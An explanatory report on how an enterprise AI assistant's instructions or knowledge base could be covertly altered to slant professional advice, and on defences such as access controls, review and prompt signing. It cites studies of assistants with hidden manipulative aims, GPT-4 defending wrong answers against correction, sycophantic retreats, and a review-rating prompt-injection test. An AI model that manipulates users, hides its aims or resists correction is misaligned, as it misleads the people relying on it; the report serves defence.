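GPT-4 resisted correction without being told to, so an attacker would not need to add that instruction. The finding is mainly about the model's replies and does not show how often consultants gave in when they were right. But it does suggest that arguing with the assistant is a risky way to test a recommendation, because the consultant may come away with more reasons to believe a false answer.

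### An assistant with a hidden aim

Other researchers have given an assistant an aim that its users did not know about, which is close to what prompt tampering does. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that in 2024 Benton and colleagues studied how language models could sabotage people's business decisions.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or data privacy. In some groups, the model's instructions contained a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting paid products. In others, the hidden aim was meant to benefit the user, and control groups used an assistant with no hidden aim. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

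Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, up or down. This average doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because it covers all the groups, including the controls, and people also change their ratings after an honest conversation. The hidden aim affected the direction of the change. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the assistant had a harmful aim. If a third of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to a half.

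Shen and colleagues also ran the conversations through several existing tools for detecting manipulation or deception. The tools' scores barely correlated with how much people changed their minds. The highest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.14. A firm that scans its assistant's answers for manipulative language may therefore miss the most influential ones.

The researchers measured beliefs right after the conversation, so the change may have faded by the next day. Fading would offer less protection at work, where a consultant may put the recommendation in a report within the hour.

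### The assistant against the experts

Professionals often have other advice, such as a specialist's memo. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested what happens when an assistant contradicts such advice. They asked 407 people in Britain to decide on a risk budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants first read an assessment by experts who recommended the budget, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, though it had instructions not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with them.

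Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. A neutral assistant that did not refer to the user's background reduced confidence in the experts most, and making it warmer or more personal weakened this effect.

The researchers gave neither side the correct answer, so people who changed their minds did not necessarily make a mistake. Every participant also talked to an assistant that opposed the experts, and some might have changed their minds anyway after rereading the case. The city was invented, so they had no knowledge of their own to draw on and nothing at stake. A consultant who commissioned the memo and knows its author would probably defend it more firmly. The experiment is most relevant to subjects that are new to her, where she has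 only the memo and the assistant to rely on.

Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to follow the assistant, although they thought it less competent. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge its advice. Other research that tested AI knowledge objectively found that people who know less are more receptive to AI. Confidence about AI and actual knowledge of it may therefore have opposite effects, so a firm should not assume that its most enthusiastic users are the most careful.

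### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

Jones and colleagues found that whether people lose faith in an AI assistant that keeps misleading them depends on whether they learn the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and updated their answers. The adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

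When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people took the adviser's record into account. By the final question, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% for the accurate adviser and 48% for the inaccurate one, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

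Staff at a consultancy rarely get such prompt feedback. They may learn within a minute that a formula doesn't work, but a bad choice of supplier can take a year to show, and even then nobody knows how the rejected bidder would have performed.

Feedback also helps less against tampering that affects a single subject. In the first experiment, 24 participants had an adviser that was right in four conversations and then argued for a false answer in the fifth. It persuaded them more often than chance, even though they had seen the correct answers along the way. An assistant that is accurate on everything except one supplier builds trust in the same way. The group was small and most people found the puzzles hard, so the result is better evidence that trust built this way can mislead people than of how often it does.

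### Changing behaviour without recognition

People can also act more safely without realising that anything is wrong. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that monitors a conversation with an AI system and warns the user about five kinds of manipulation, including brand bias, in which the system keeps favouring a particular product. The tool uses a separate model, so its warnings don't depend on the assistant's honesty.

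The researchers registered their main tests in advance and ran an experiment with 150 people. Participants planned a trip and did research for a work presentation, using an assistant scripted to manipulate them. A control group had no help against the manipulation. Two groups got an explanation of such tactics beforehand, and two got a warning when the tool detected one. In each pair, one group also had to write a response to the tool's prompts.

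Most people in every group, and 80% of participants overall, did not flag a single manipulative message. But participants who got a simple warning at the right moment followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the control group. This was the only version of the tool with a statistically significant effect. Participants who also had to write a response followed 63%, which was not clearly different from either figure. Explaining the tactics in advance did not significantly reduce compliance.

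The warning worked even though people became no better at spotting manipulation, or at least no more inclined to report it. Conversely, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised that an assistant was steering their shopping but still often chose the promoted product. In another experiment they cite, fewer than one in four shoppers noticed the steering, and labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce its effect. The number of people who notice an attack is therefore an incomplete measure of how many it would harm.

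Each group had only about 30 people, so the 18-point drop needs to be replicated before a firm relies on it. Even with the warning, more than half of the manipulative recommendations succeeded. The tool also uses only the text of the conversation, so it might flag an assistant that keeps praising Cedar, but it could not detect that Cedar's risk score should be 38 instead of 30.

### Which other cues help?

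The review by Blanchard and colleagues compares such measures across 18 studies. It covers advisers that organisations provide to customers, patients or employees, and false statements that models make by accident. It distinguishes between suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which other researchers often mix up. Someone may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error.

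General warnings, which don't identify the specific statements to doubt, have the weakest record. In one trial, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. In another study, information that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false statements they read.

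Citations seem to help more, because they make answers easier to check. In one large experiment, explanations without sources made people rely more on the assistant whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because a reasoned answer feels complete. Asking an assistant to explain its choice of supplier may therefore make the consultant more confident without giving her anything to verify.

Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail also helped people find errors in three kinds of task, but they would be less useful against tampering. If a firm has learned that its assistant is weak on tax law and strong on company accounts, staff will check its tax answers most closely, and an attacker can tamper with its answers about accounts instead.

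Making users more cautious does not always help either, because an assistant is of little use to a firm if its users distrust everything it says equally. In an experiment with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words both reduced reliance on wrong advice in some settings, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad.

Blanchard and colleagues found little research on advisers that carry an organisation's own name. They point out that a firm that promotes its tool as reliable encourages people to treat the output as already checked. An employee may reasonably assume that somebody has vetted the assistant on the company's intranet, and that assumption would help an attacker.

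### Why asking the assistant to check itself is weak

Many users check a doubtful answer by asking the assistant whether it is sure. Suppose the consultant does this after the assistant has recommended Cedar over Alder. The model reviews its answer under the same rule that distorted it, probably using the same retrieved passages, and recommends Cedar again.

A professional who challenges the assistant's recommendation learns little from its reaction. It may defend the recommendation, as GPT-4 did with the BCG consultants, or back down because models tend to agree with users. In the second case, it would perhaps have abandoned a correct answer just as readily. Repeating the question in a new conversation removes the earlier answer from the context but leaves the system prompt and the knowledge base unchanged.

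Checking an answer with a different model helps only to the extent that the model reads different text. If the firm's software gives it the same false report, it may reach the same conclusion. GPT-5, for example, accepted Chen and colleagues' false report of a plane crash. A second assistant from another supplier, with its own instructions and access to other sources, is a better check, though a consultant may not be allowed to give it confidential bids.

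Asking again still helps with ordinary slips, since a model may correct a sum or withdraw an invented reference. Asking for the exact passage behind a claim is also useful, provided the consultant then opens the document herself.

### Checks that do not depend on the assistant

A check is independent if whatever corrupted the answer could not also have corrupted the check. Which checks are independent depends on what the attacker changed.

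| Check | If someone altered the instructions | If someone planted a false document | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same assistant again | Weak | Weak | It uses the same text |
| Opening the cited source | Good | Weak if that source is the false one | It does not reveal what the answer left out |
| Recomputing a figure | Good | Good if the inputs come from elsewhere | It works only for numbers with a known method |
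| Asking a colleague | Good | Good | It fails if the colleague relies on the same assistant or document |
| Consulting an outside record, such as filed accounts | Good | Good | It takes time, and some facts have no public record |

Opening the source is the easiest of these checks, but the consultant has to read it with a question in mind. If the assistant has described Cedar's debts as manageable, she should look for the debts and not just confirm that the page exists. To find something the assistant has left out, she has to look for documents the answer doesn't mention, for instance by searching the project library for the supplier's name without using the assistant.

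Recomputing works well for scores and totals. If the firm's method for rating suppliers is written down, she can apply it to Cedar's figures, get 38 and see that the assistant reported 30. She only needs to check the winner and the runner-up, rather than all five suppliers, to expose a deduction that changed the order of those two, though she would miss a penalty on a supplier further down. She can't do this check if the assistant gives a score without a method that a person could repeat, which is a good reason to keep such methods simple.

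A colleague helps most when he forms his view before he sees the assistant's answer. The consultant can draw on what he knows by asking "Who would you pick?" rather than "Does Cedar look right to you?", which invites agreement. She can also write down her own ranking before she sees the answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review earlier experiments in which measures like these, which make people think before they accept a recommendation, reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. However, three such measures failed in a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

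These checks take time, and staff who had to verify everything would gain little from an assistant. But the experiments suggest that staff who check only what looks suspicious will check very few manipulated answers. Firms can instead require an independent check whenever an answer determines something important, such as the winner of a contract or a figure in an audit opinion. Routinely adding up the questionnaire, for example, would reveal a wrong score even if it didn't look odd.

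### Would an expert see it anyway?

Volunteers on Prolific are probably a poor guide to how well experienced professionals would spot gross errors in their own field. An auditor who has read hundreds of balance sheets knows what a healthy one looks like, and a tax lawyer would not accept an invented deadline for a return she files every year.

Some evidence supports the view that professionals would notice a manipulated answer. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people recognised a bad human adviser without being told the right answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. Experts' own knowledge gives them feedback that the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments lacked. In those experiments, AI advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but only with people who had been very confident in their first answer.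 Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey of office workers that links confidence in one's own ability at a task with more critical thinking, and confidence in the AI with less.

But an attacker has little reason to make a gross error when a small change can decide a close contest like the one between Cedar and Alder. An expert who can rule out a bankrupt supplier at a glance can't tell as easily that 30 should be 38. The BCG consultants were working within their own profession, on a problem that most of their colleagues solved without AI, and a plausible analysis still led many of them to the wrong brand.

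The expert best able to spot a manipulated answer may also never see it. For example, a junior consultant might ask the assistant to compare suppliers, copy the comparison into a slide and send it to a partner, who knows the industry but sees neither the assistant's reply nor its sources. The partner will probably catch a conclusion that contradicts what he knows. If the recommendation seems reasonable, he will check the slide's wording and arithmetic, which may be correct even if the answer was manipulated. If the recommendation concerns a small supplier in an unfamiliar market, he may know no more about it than the junior consultant does.

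An expert's review is therefore a good defence against crude attacks, such as a prompt that plays down every risk, and against false statements about facts she already knows. Her expertise helps against a small bias in a close decision mainly if she checks the original figures or forms her own view before reading the recommendation. Many people may receive answers with the same bias, which makes it more likely that one of them will catch it, but no individual should count on noticing it.

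## How far could one change spread before it was found?

Suppose someone slips a biased rule into the system prompt of an assistant as busy as Lilli. Nobody has measured how many answers such a change would distort in a real firm, but a simple multiplication gives an idea of the scale:

affected answers = prompts per day × share on the targeted subject × success rate × share not noticed × days until discovery.

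Lilli's stated volume of 500,000 prompts a month is about 16,700 a day. The other inputs are assumptions. Say that 0.5% of prompts concern the targeted subject, that the rule changes the answer in 80% of those cases, and that the firm takes 30 days to discover it. For the share not noticed, take 91.4%, because people noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases in the hijacked-assistant experiment by Li and colleagues. Then

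16,700 × 0.005 × 0.8 × 0.914 × 30 ≈ 1,830.

That is about 61 unnoticed distorted answers a day. The number of damaged decisions would be smaller, because one consultant may ask ten questions about the same contract and never use half the replies.

### Which inputs matter most

Doubling any of the five inputs doubles the result, so an input matters more the further it could be from its assumed value. The table varies one input at a time, using ranges that are rough judgements.

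| Input | Assumed value | Possible range | Affected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per month | 500,000 | 500,000 to 2.2 million | 1,830 to 8,040 |
| Share on the targeted subject | 0.5% | 0.004% to 10% | 15 to 36,600 |
| Success rate | 80% | 20% to 99% | 460 to 2,260 |
| Share not noticed | 91.4% | 75% to 97.3% | 1,500 to 1,950 |
| Days until discovery | 30 | 1 to 365 | 61 to 22,200 |

How far a change spreads depends far more on the targeted share and the time until discovery than on the other factors. The attacker chooses the share, which is 0.004% for a change aimed at 20 bid comparisons a month and 10% for a general instruction to play down risks. The time until discovery depends mostly on the firm.

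Helping more readers notice a problem has little direct effect on the total. An interrupting alert like the one Li and colleagues tested, which raised the share who noticed to 25%, would reduce it only from 1,830 to 1,500. Noticing helps much more if the reader reports the problem, because a report can end the tampering for everyone.

The monthly volume of prompts is uncertain. McKinsey wrote of more than 500,000 prompts a month "and growing" about a year after Lilli's launch in July 2023, and CodeWall may have repeated that figure in 2026. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that over 75% of McKinsey's roughly 40,000 staff used Lilli every month. Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Is Using AI to Create PowerPoints* adds that users turn to it 17 times a week on average, which would mean about 2.2 million uses a month. But 500,000 prompts a month works out at about 17 per user each month, so somebody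 may have confused weeks with months.

### More readers, more chances of a report

In a large firm, a change that distorts many answers also reaches many people who could report it. If each of *n* affected readers independently recognises and reports the problem with probability *r*, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

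In Li and colleagues' experiment, 2.7% could describe how the attack worked. If *r* is 2.7%, the chance that at least one reader reports the change is about 94% with 100 readers and 13% with five.

The real rate is probably much lower. Participants were answering a direct question, whereas a consultant has to raise the matter unprompted, during a working day, and know whom to tell. The next table also shows the chance of a report if only one in ten, or one in a hundred, of those who could describe the problem would report it.

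| Affected readers | *r* = 2.7% | *r* = 0.27% | *r* = 0.027% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 94% | 24% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 93% | 24% |

On average, the first report comes after 1/*r* distorted answers, however large the firm is. At a reporting rate of 2.7%, that is 37 answers. The assistant in the first estimate gives about 67 distorted answers a day, so if a different person reads each one, the chance of a report on the first day is 84%. The assumption of 30 days therefore doesn't fit that rate. For the change to have an even chance of going unreported for a month, staff would have to report only about one distorted answer in 2,900.

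A narrow change can last much longer than a crude, wide one, which tends to be obvious to users, as it was when Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If a narrow change affects 20 questions a month and works on 16 of them, the first report takes more than two months on average at the 2.7% rate, and almost two years at 0.27%.

A report may not expose the tampering right away, because the help desk may file it as an ordinary AI mistake. If the firm investigates only after three complaints about the same subject, the average number of distorted answers before an investigation begins triples, from 37 to 111.

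The weakest assumption in this calculation is that readers are independent, because some changes are harder for all readers to recognise. Suppose half of all possible changes are so subtle that nobody recognises them, while 5.4% of readers recognise and report each of the others. The average reporting rate is still 2.7%, but the chance that at least one of 100 readers reports a change falls from 94% to about 50%, and it would still be about 50% with a thousand readers.

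Readers also influence each other. A consultant who thinks an answer is odd may drop the matter when her manager finds it reasonable. But one message in a team chat can also make twenty people recheck answers they had accepted.

### When every team gets the same wrong answer

A firm can cope with scattered errors more easily than identical ones. Suppose two consultants separately ask an assistant that has not been tampered with to choose among five suppliers. Each gets the wrong supplier 20% of the time, spread evenly over the four wrong choices. Both get the right supplier 64% of the time and the same wrong one 1% of the time. When their answers match, they are right more than 98% of the time, so comparing answers is a good check.

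Now suppose someone has altered the instructions so that each consultant gets Cedar, a wrong choice, 80% of the time and the right supplier otherwise. Both get Cedar in 64% of cases and the right supplier in 4%. Their answers match 68% of the time, compared with 65% before, so the consultants see nothing unusual, but 94% of the matches are now wrong.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, called algorithmic monoculture. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theory, as summarised in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), institutions that share a model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having many decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still produce a worse overall result than noisy, independent evaluators. Each team at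 a consultancy may likewise be right to prefer the assistant to its own rough judgement, while the firm as a whole becomes easier to mislead.

A chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, so "perfectly correlated" is too strong a term for them. In the example, one consultant in five still gets the right supplier.

Identical errors can also harm several clients in the same way. If the firm advises six companies that buy in one market, all six may come to depend on Cedar and be exposed if it cannot pay its debts. Alder, the supplier that should have won, may lose six contracts. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls this outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. If the clients compare their conclusions, they will find that independent companies agree, although all of them relied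 on the same assistant.

A second model only partly reduces the problem. In Bommasani's tests, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a model had mixed effects that depended on how developers had adapted it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' mistakes are correlated too. A second assistant with its own instructions wouldn't contain the planted rule, but it might share an ordinary error with the first.

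The firm's filing habits can spread the damage. Consultants turn answers into slides and save them in the project library, where the assistant may later retrieve them. Restoring the system prompt stops the prompt from distorting new answers, but the old distorted answers stay in the library and appear to be human work.

### Errors that passed a firm's review

Professional firms review their work before releasing it, and a good reviewer could catch a distorted answer. But accidental AI errors sometimes get past review, and they have many opportunities to do so. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* reports a survey by Britain's Management Consultancies Association in which 76% of firms said they use AI for research and about two thirds said they use it to produce written content.

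In July 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm gave the federal government a report on automated welfare penalties. The report cited works that do not exist. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations mentions two attributed to a legal scholar, who confirmed that neither was real, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. The similar titles may help explain how such references get past a reviewer. An outside researcher raised the alarm, and Deloitte agreed in October to refund part of the fee, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. The researcher found up to 20 errors, AP (2025) reported, and the department kept the recommendations unchanged. Deloitte (2025) admitted in its apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

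The following month, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a similar problem in a health workforce plan for a Canadian province. The plan cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers.

A third Deloitte report, on merging three universities in Western Australia, contained fake references and wrong sums, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026). In one scenario, the report gave the total of A$514 million and A$145 million in costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises The Guardian's findings. Deloitte said in the report that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. This doesn't establish that AI caused the arithmetic errors, but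 anyone could have caught them by checking the addition. According to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026), "internet sleuths" found them.

Deloitte called the mistakes minor and said they did not affect its cost-benefit analysis. But in November the state suspended the firm from most government work for three months and demanded the whole A$166,000 fee back, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, a rewrite of an ABC News report.

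Law firms have had the same trouble. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported that the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent a bankruptcy judge a letter of apology on 18 April 2026 for an emergency motion with invented citations. According to the letter, the firm had mandatory AI training and told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", but the lawyers on the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's separate review of citations missed the errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reported about 40 corrections across several documents. In Delaware, a court fined a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-aided brief but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery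 Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

These cases show that a wrong statement from an AI system can pass through a large firm and reach a client or a judge, but not how often this happens. Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen* lists five cases from Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms, all discovered by outsiders, and notes that such a list cannot show how many errors the firms caught in time. GPTZero, which found four of the five, sells software for detecting such errors.

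Discovery was also slow in some of these cases. KPMG published a report on corporate AI use in October 2025 and began removing it from its websites eight months later, after GPTZero identified false claims about organisations including the bank UBS and London's transport authority. 444's *Mesterséges intelligencia hallucinációival volt tele a mesterséges intelligencia előnyeiről szóló KPMG-jelentés* (2026) reports that several trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had cited KPMG's findings by then. An Accenture report on farming in Africa was online for a year before GPTZero rejected 15 of its 89 sources, though Accenture blames human error. If a firm also took eight months to discover an altered prompt, the first estimate would rise from 1,830 answers to almost 15,000.

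Both were public reports that anyone could check. The EY study on loyalty schemes that GPTZero criticised in May 2026 was also public, and EY said it had no connection to client projects, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. Advice to a private client has far fewer readers. A slanted supplier comparison may also cite only genuine documents, in which case a reviewer who only checked that the sources exist would approve it.

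### Has anyone done this to a professional firm?

None of these accounts attributes the errors to tampering. Neither they nor the coverage of the break-ins at McKinsey, BCG and Bain includes a confirmed case of someone covertly altering the advice that a professional firm's assistant gives. CodeWall lists "poisoned advice" among what an attacker could have done with Lilli. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes how a poisoned prompt could make an assistant leave out key evidence or overlook that a message to a lawyer is confidential, but it names no firm where this happened.

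The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence against frequent, crude tampering, which would probably have led to complaints that somebody traced to the prompt. It is much weaker evidence against narrow changes. If a change affects five readers, there is an 87% chance that none of them reports it, even at the generous reporting rate of 2.7%. A firm that found such a change might also prefer to fix it without disclosing it.

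## How can a firm stop its assistant's instructions from being changed?

An intruder can change an assistant's stored instructions only if they can reach the database, they have permission to write to it, and the assistant loads whatever text is stored there. A firm can put controls at each of these points, so that one programming mistake is not enough to let an intruder change what the assistant tells everyone. If CodeWall's account of Lilli is right, several of these controls were missing.

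### Closing the way in

Every endpoint should require proof of identity, including endpoints that seem harmless. CodeWall says it exploited an endpoint that only recorded searches. The white paper *Critical AI Security Guidelines* advises against unauthenticated access to an AI system's API "unless absolutely necessary". A firm can enforce this by having its gateway refuse all requests to an endpoint until somebody has set an access rule for it, so that any endpoint the developers forgot about stays closed.

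After confirming who the user is, the server also has to check whether that person may read or change the particular record. Promptfoo counts this check among those missing at Lilli. Without it, any logged-in employee could overwrite another team's assistant by putting that assistant's number in a request. Neither check stops an intruder who has a valid password, such as the one CodeWall says it found in the code of Bain's website.

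The contents of a request must also stay out of the database command. Parameterised queries do this for values by sending them separately from the command, but they can't do it for field names, because SQL does not accept a parameter in place of a column name. Software that lets a request choose its fields therefore needs a fixed list of allowed fields. For example, if a search endpoint accepts the fields "query" and "date", the code can translate each into a column name that the programmers wrote and reject anything else. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, recommends a targeted review of any code that builds commands from field names.

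### Limiting what an intruder can write

Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) points out that no organisation can get every endpoint and every release right. A firm therefore needs further controls for when the outer ones fail. One is to keep the prompts in a different database from the chat messages and search logs, so that someone who exploits a flaw in the search log can damage the log without reaching the prompts. This works only if the two databases also have different accounts, because an attacker who gets into a powerful account shared by both could still change the prompts.

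The running assistant also does not need to change its own instructions. It reads them, perhaps thousands of times a day, but needs to write only data such as chat messages. The firm can therefore give it a database account that can read the instructions but not change them. If an attacker gets the assistant's software to send a command that would overwrite the instructions, the database rejects the command. The account that can change them belongs to a separate release process, which runs only after someone has approved a change.

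These measures work well against outsiders. They do little about an administrator, who can use the release account or grant themselves new permissions.

### A second person and a record of versions

A firm can keep its assistant's prompts in version control, the system programmers use to store every version of their code and record who changed it, when, and which words differ. The firm can also require a second person to approve each change before it takes effect. Authors should not be able to approve their own changes, and the reviewer should see the exact words that differ, because one new sentence is easy to miss when rereading a prompt of several thousand words.

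A review process reliably protects an assistant's instructions only if the live system blocks any text that has not passed review. xAI already had a review process for prompts when somebody changed Grok's instructions without going through it.

Review also works only if the reviewer can recognise a harmful change, and the rule about certificates would probably pass. Automated screening may not help much either, since the filters that Pham and Le tried missed most of their poisoned prompts. A better safeguard is to ask for the reason for the change, confirm it with the person responsible for purchasing policy, and run sample comparisons under the old and new prompts. The comparisons would reveal Cedar's jump to first place only if they included a close contest with a certificate holder, so the person who proposes the change shouldn't choose the samples.

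Approval takes time, which is a problem when a prompt is already causing harm. In an emergency, a firm can let one person replace the prompt with an earlier approved version, while still requiring two people for new text.

### Checking a signature at every load

Even with these controls, an altered prompt may end up in the store. A digital signature lets the assistant detect the alteration before using the prompt. Suppose a reviewer has just approved version 14 of the purchasing assistant's prompt.

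1. The release process joins the text *t* to a short description *m*, which contains the assistant's name, the version number and an expiry date.
2. It computes the hash *h* = H(*t* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means placing one text after the other. H is usually SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits.
3. A key service outside the application produces the signature *σ* = Sign(*SK*, *h*). The private key *SK* never leaves that service.
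4. The release process saves *t*, *m* and *σ* in the prompt store.
5. Whenever the assistant needs the prompt, a small program called the loader reads all three, computes the hash again as *h′*, and runs Verify(*PK*, *h′*, *σ*). The public key *PK* can check signatures but cannot make them.
6. If the result is true, the loader passes the prompt on. If it is false, the loader raises an alarm and either stops or uses the last approved version.

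Suppose the approved prompt says "Treat certificates as unverified claims" and an intruder changes "unverified" to "verified". The loader now computes a completely different hash from the one that was signed, so the signature check fails. The chance that an edited text has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷. Even a one-character edit has this effect. Adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its SHA-256 hash from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25.

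Because the check ignores meaning, it will also reject a prompt if a program has changed only the line breaks. The firm has to settle the exact format of the text before signing it, or staff will soon get used to false alarms.

A stored hash needs a signature, because an intruder who can edit the prompt may also be able to replace the hash beside it. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) addresses the same weakness in firmware, the software that starts a computer. Its design uses a signed hash because an attacker could edit the storage area that holds the hash. The loader's copy of the public key needs similar protection. If it were kept in the prompt store, an intruder could replace the prompt, the signature and the key together.

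The signature must also cover everything that acts as an instruction. *BadEngram* (2026) describes attacks on the files of a language model with a built-in memory table. The attacks changed only the parameters that connect the table to the rest of the model, so checking the table alone would have missed them. The paper's verifier checks the files against a signed list of all approved files and rejects any that are missing, extra or modified. When the researchers installed the attack in a full model, the verifier flagged exactly the six altered components. For an enterprise assistant, the list should include the worked examples, the tool descriptions and the setting that selects which prompt to load.

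Stopping is the safest response when a check fails. *Resolving the Correct Library* (2026) describes a system that applies signatures to shared software components and ends the program at once if the signature on its approved list is invalid. But if a firm's assistant did the same, anyone who could corrupt the prompt could shut the assistant down for tens of thousands of people.

Falling back to an earlier prompt keeps the assistant running but gives intruders another way to attack. Old prompts still have valid signatures, so an intruder could restore one with a known weakness, or corrupt the current prompt so that the loader falls back to the weak one. *TrustMee* (2026) calls the replay of old signed software a rollback attack and limits it with expiry dates and a way to revoke signatures early. A firm can also keep a single fallback prompt outside the store and replace that prompt whenever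 a fault is found in it.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature shows that someone with the key signed this exact text, not that the text is good advice. If a reviewer approves the certificate rule, the release process signs it and the loader accepts it every time. *BadEngram* notes this limit for model files, and adds that signatures also don't protect against an intruder who takes over the signing system or against changes made after the check.

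Someone who steals the private key can sign anything. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, recommends replacing service-level keys every 30 to 90 days and using different keys for testing and live systems, so that a stolen key is useful for less time and in fewer places. A public or widely shared log of signatures helps too, because the thief's signature would appear there without a matching approval. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) requires such a log entry before a tool can run.

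Signing the prompt also doesn't protect the material the assistant retrieves. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing the lists of numbers that represent stored passages, which would reveal any change made after the embedding model produced them. This would detect an intruder's tampering with the search index, but not a supplier's report that was already false when the firm filed it.

Finally, a router, a plug-in or a faulty program inside the firm may add text to the prompt after the loader has approved it. Checking the prompt as close to the model as possible leaves less of the route unprotected, but the firm can't protect all of it while an outside company runs the last part.

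### Signing every piece of the context

Some researchers propose signing all the text that reaches the model, so that the model can tell the firm's instructions from a stranger's. In Peh's design, software attaches a signed label to each piece of text, stating its source, its type, and whether the model should trust it. A security gateway checks the signatures and rejects the whole request if any is invalid. The model must then obey only the pieces labelled as trusted instructions.

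Peh tested this in October 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated restaurant reviews, some of which contained a false "end of review" marker and an order to give a score of 100. Without labels, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded, but none did with labels and an instruction to respect them. Checking and signing took 2.24 milliseconds per request, about 0.04% of the total time. At Lilli's reported volume, that would take about 37 seconds of computing a day.

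The low cost matters more to a firm than the perfect score. Peh did not test unsigned labels with the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signatures contributed to the fall from 260 to zero. The models may just have followed a clear warning not to obey the reviews. The signatures do prevent an outsider from forging a trusted label, but Peh tested forgery only once. All 300 attacks were also similar, and Peh calls the results a proof of concept.

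Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, go further and sign each new instruction that an AI agent writes for itself while working on a task. Every instruction inherits the limits of the one before it and can only add to them. If *P* is the earlier instruction and *P′* the later one, then

permissions(*P′*) ⊆ permissions(*P*).

An agent that isn't allowed to open password files at the start therefore can't gain that permission ten steps later. Rajagopalan and Rao claim 100% detection across six types of attack, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They don't say how many attacks they ran, and they took the overhead figure from an earlier report on the platform of MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works. Their full evaluation was still to come.

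The method would also do little about slanted advice. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that it can't stop the misuse of legitimate permissions, and *Encrypted Prompt* (2025) reports the same weakness in a similar scheme. The purchasing assistant is allowed to compare Cedar with Alder, so a dishonest comparison doesn't violate its permissions.

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) claims complete protection within its own threat model while keeping "93% output fidelity", which suggests that labelling the text can affect ordinary answers. It uses HMAC, which is faster than public-key signatures but creates and checks each label with the same secret key. This is a disadvantage for stored prompts, because an intruder who took over the running assistant would find the key and could approve their own text. With public-key signatures, the intruder would find only a key for checking labels.

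### Assistants that staff write themselves

Two-person approval is realistic for the few prompts that a central team maintains, but much less realistic for the assistants that staff create. CodeWall counted 384,000 of these at McKinsey. If staff changed each one only once a year, reviewers would face about 1,540 changes every working day. Even at five minutes per change, which is little time to find a disguised bias, the reviews would occupy 16 people full time.

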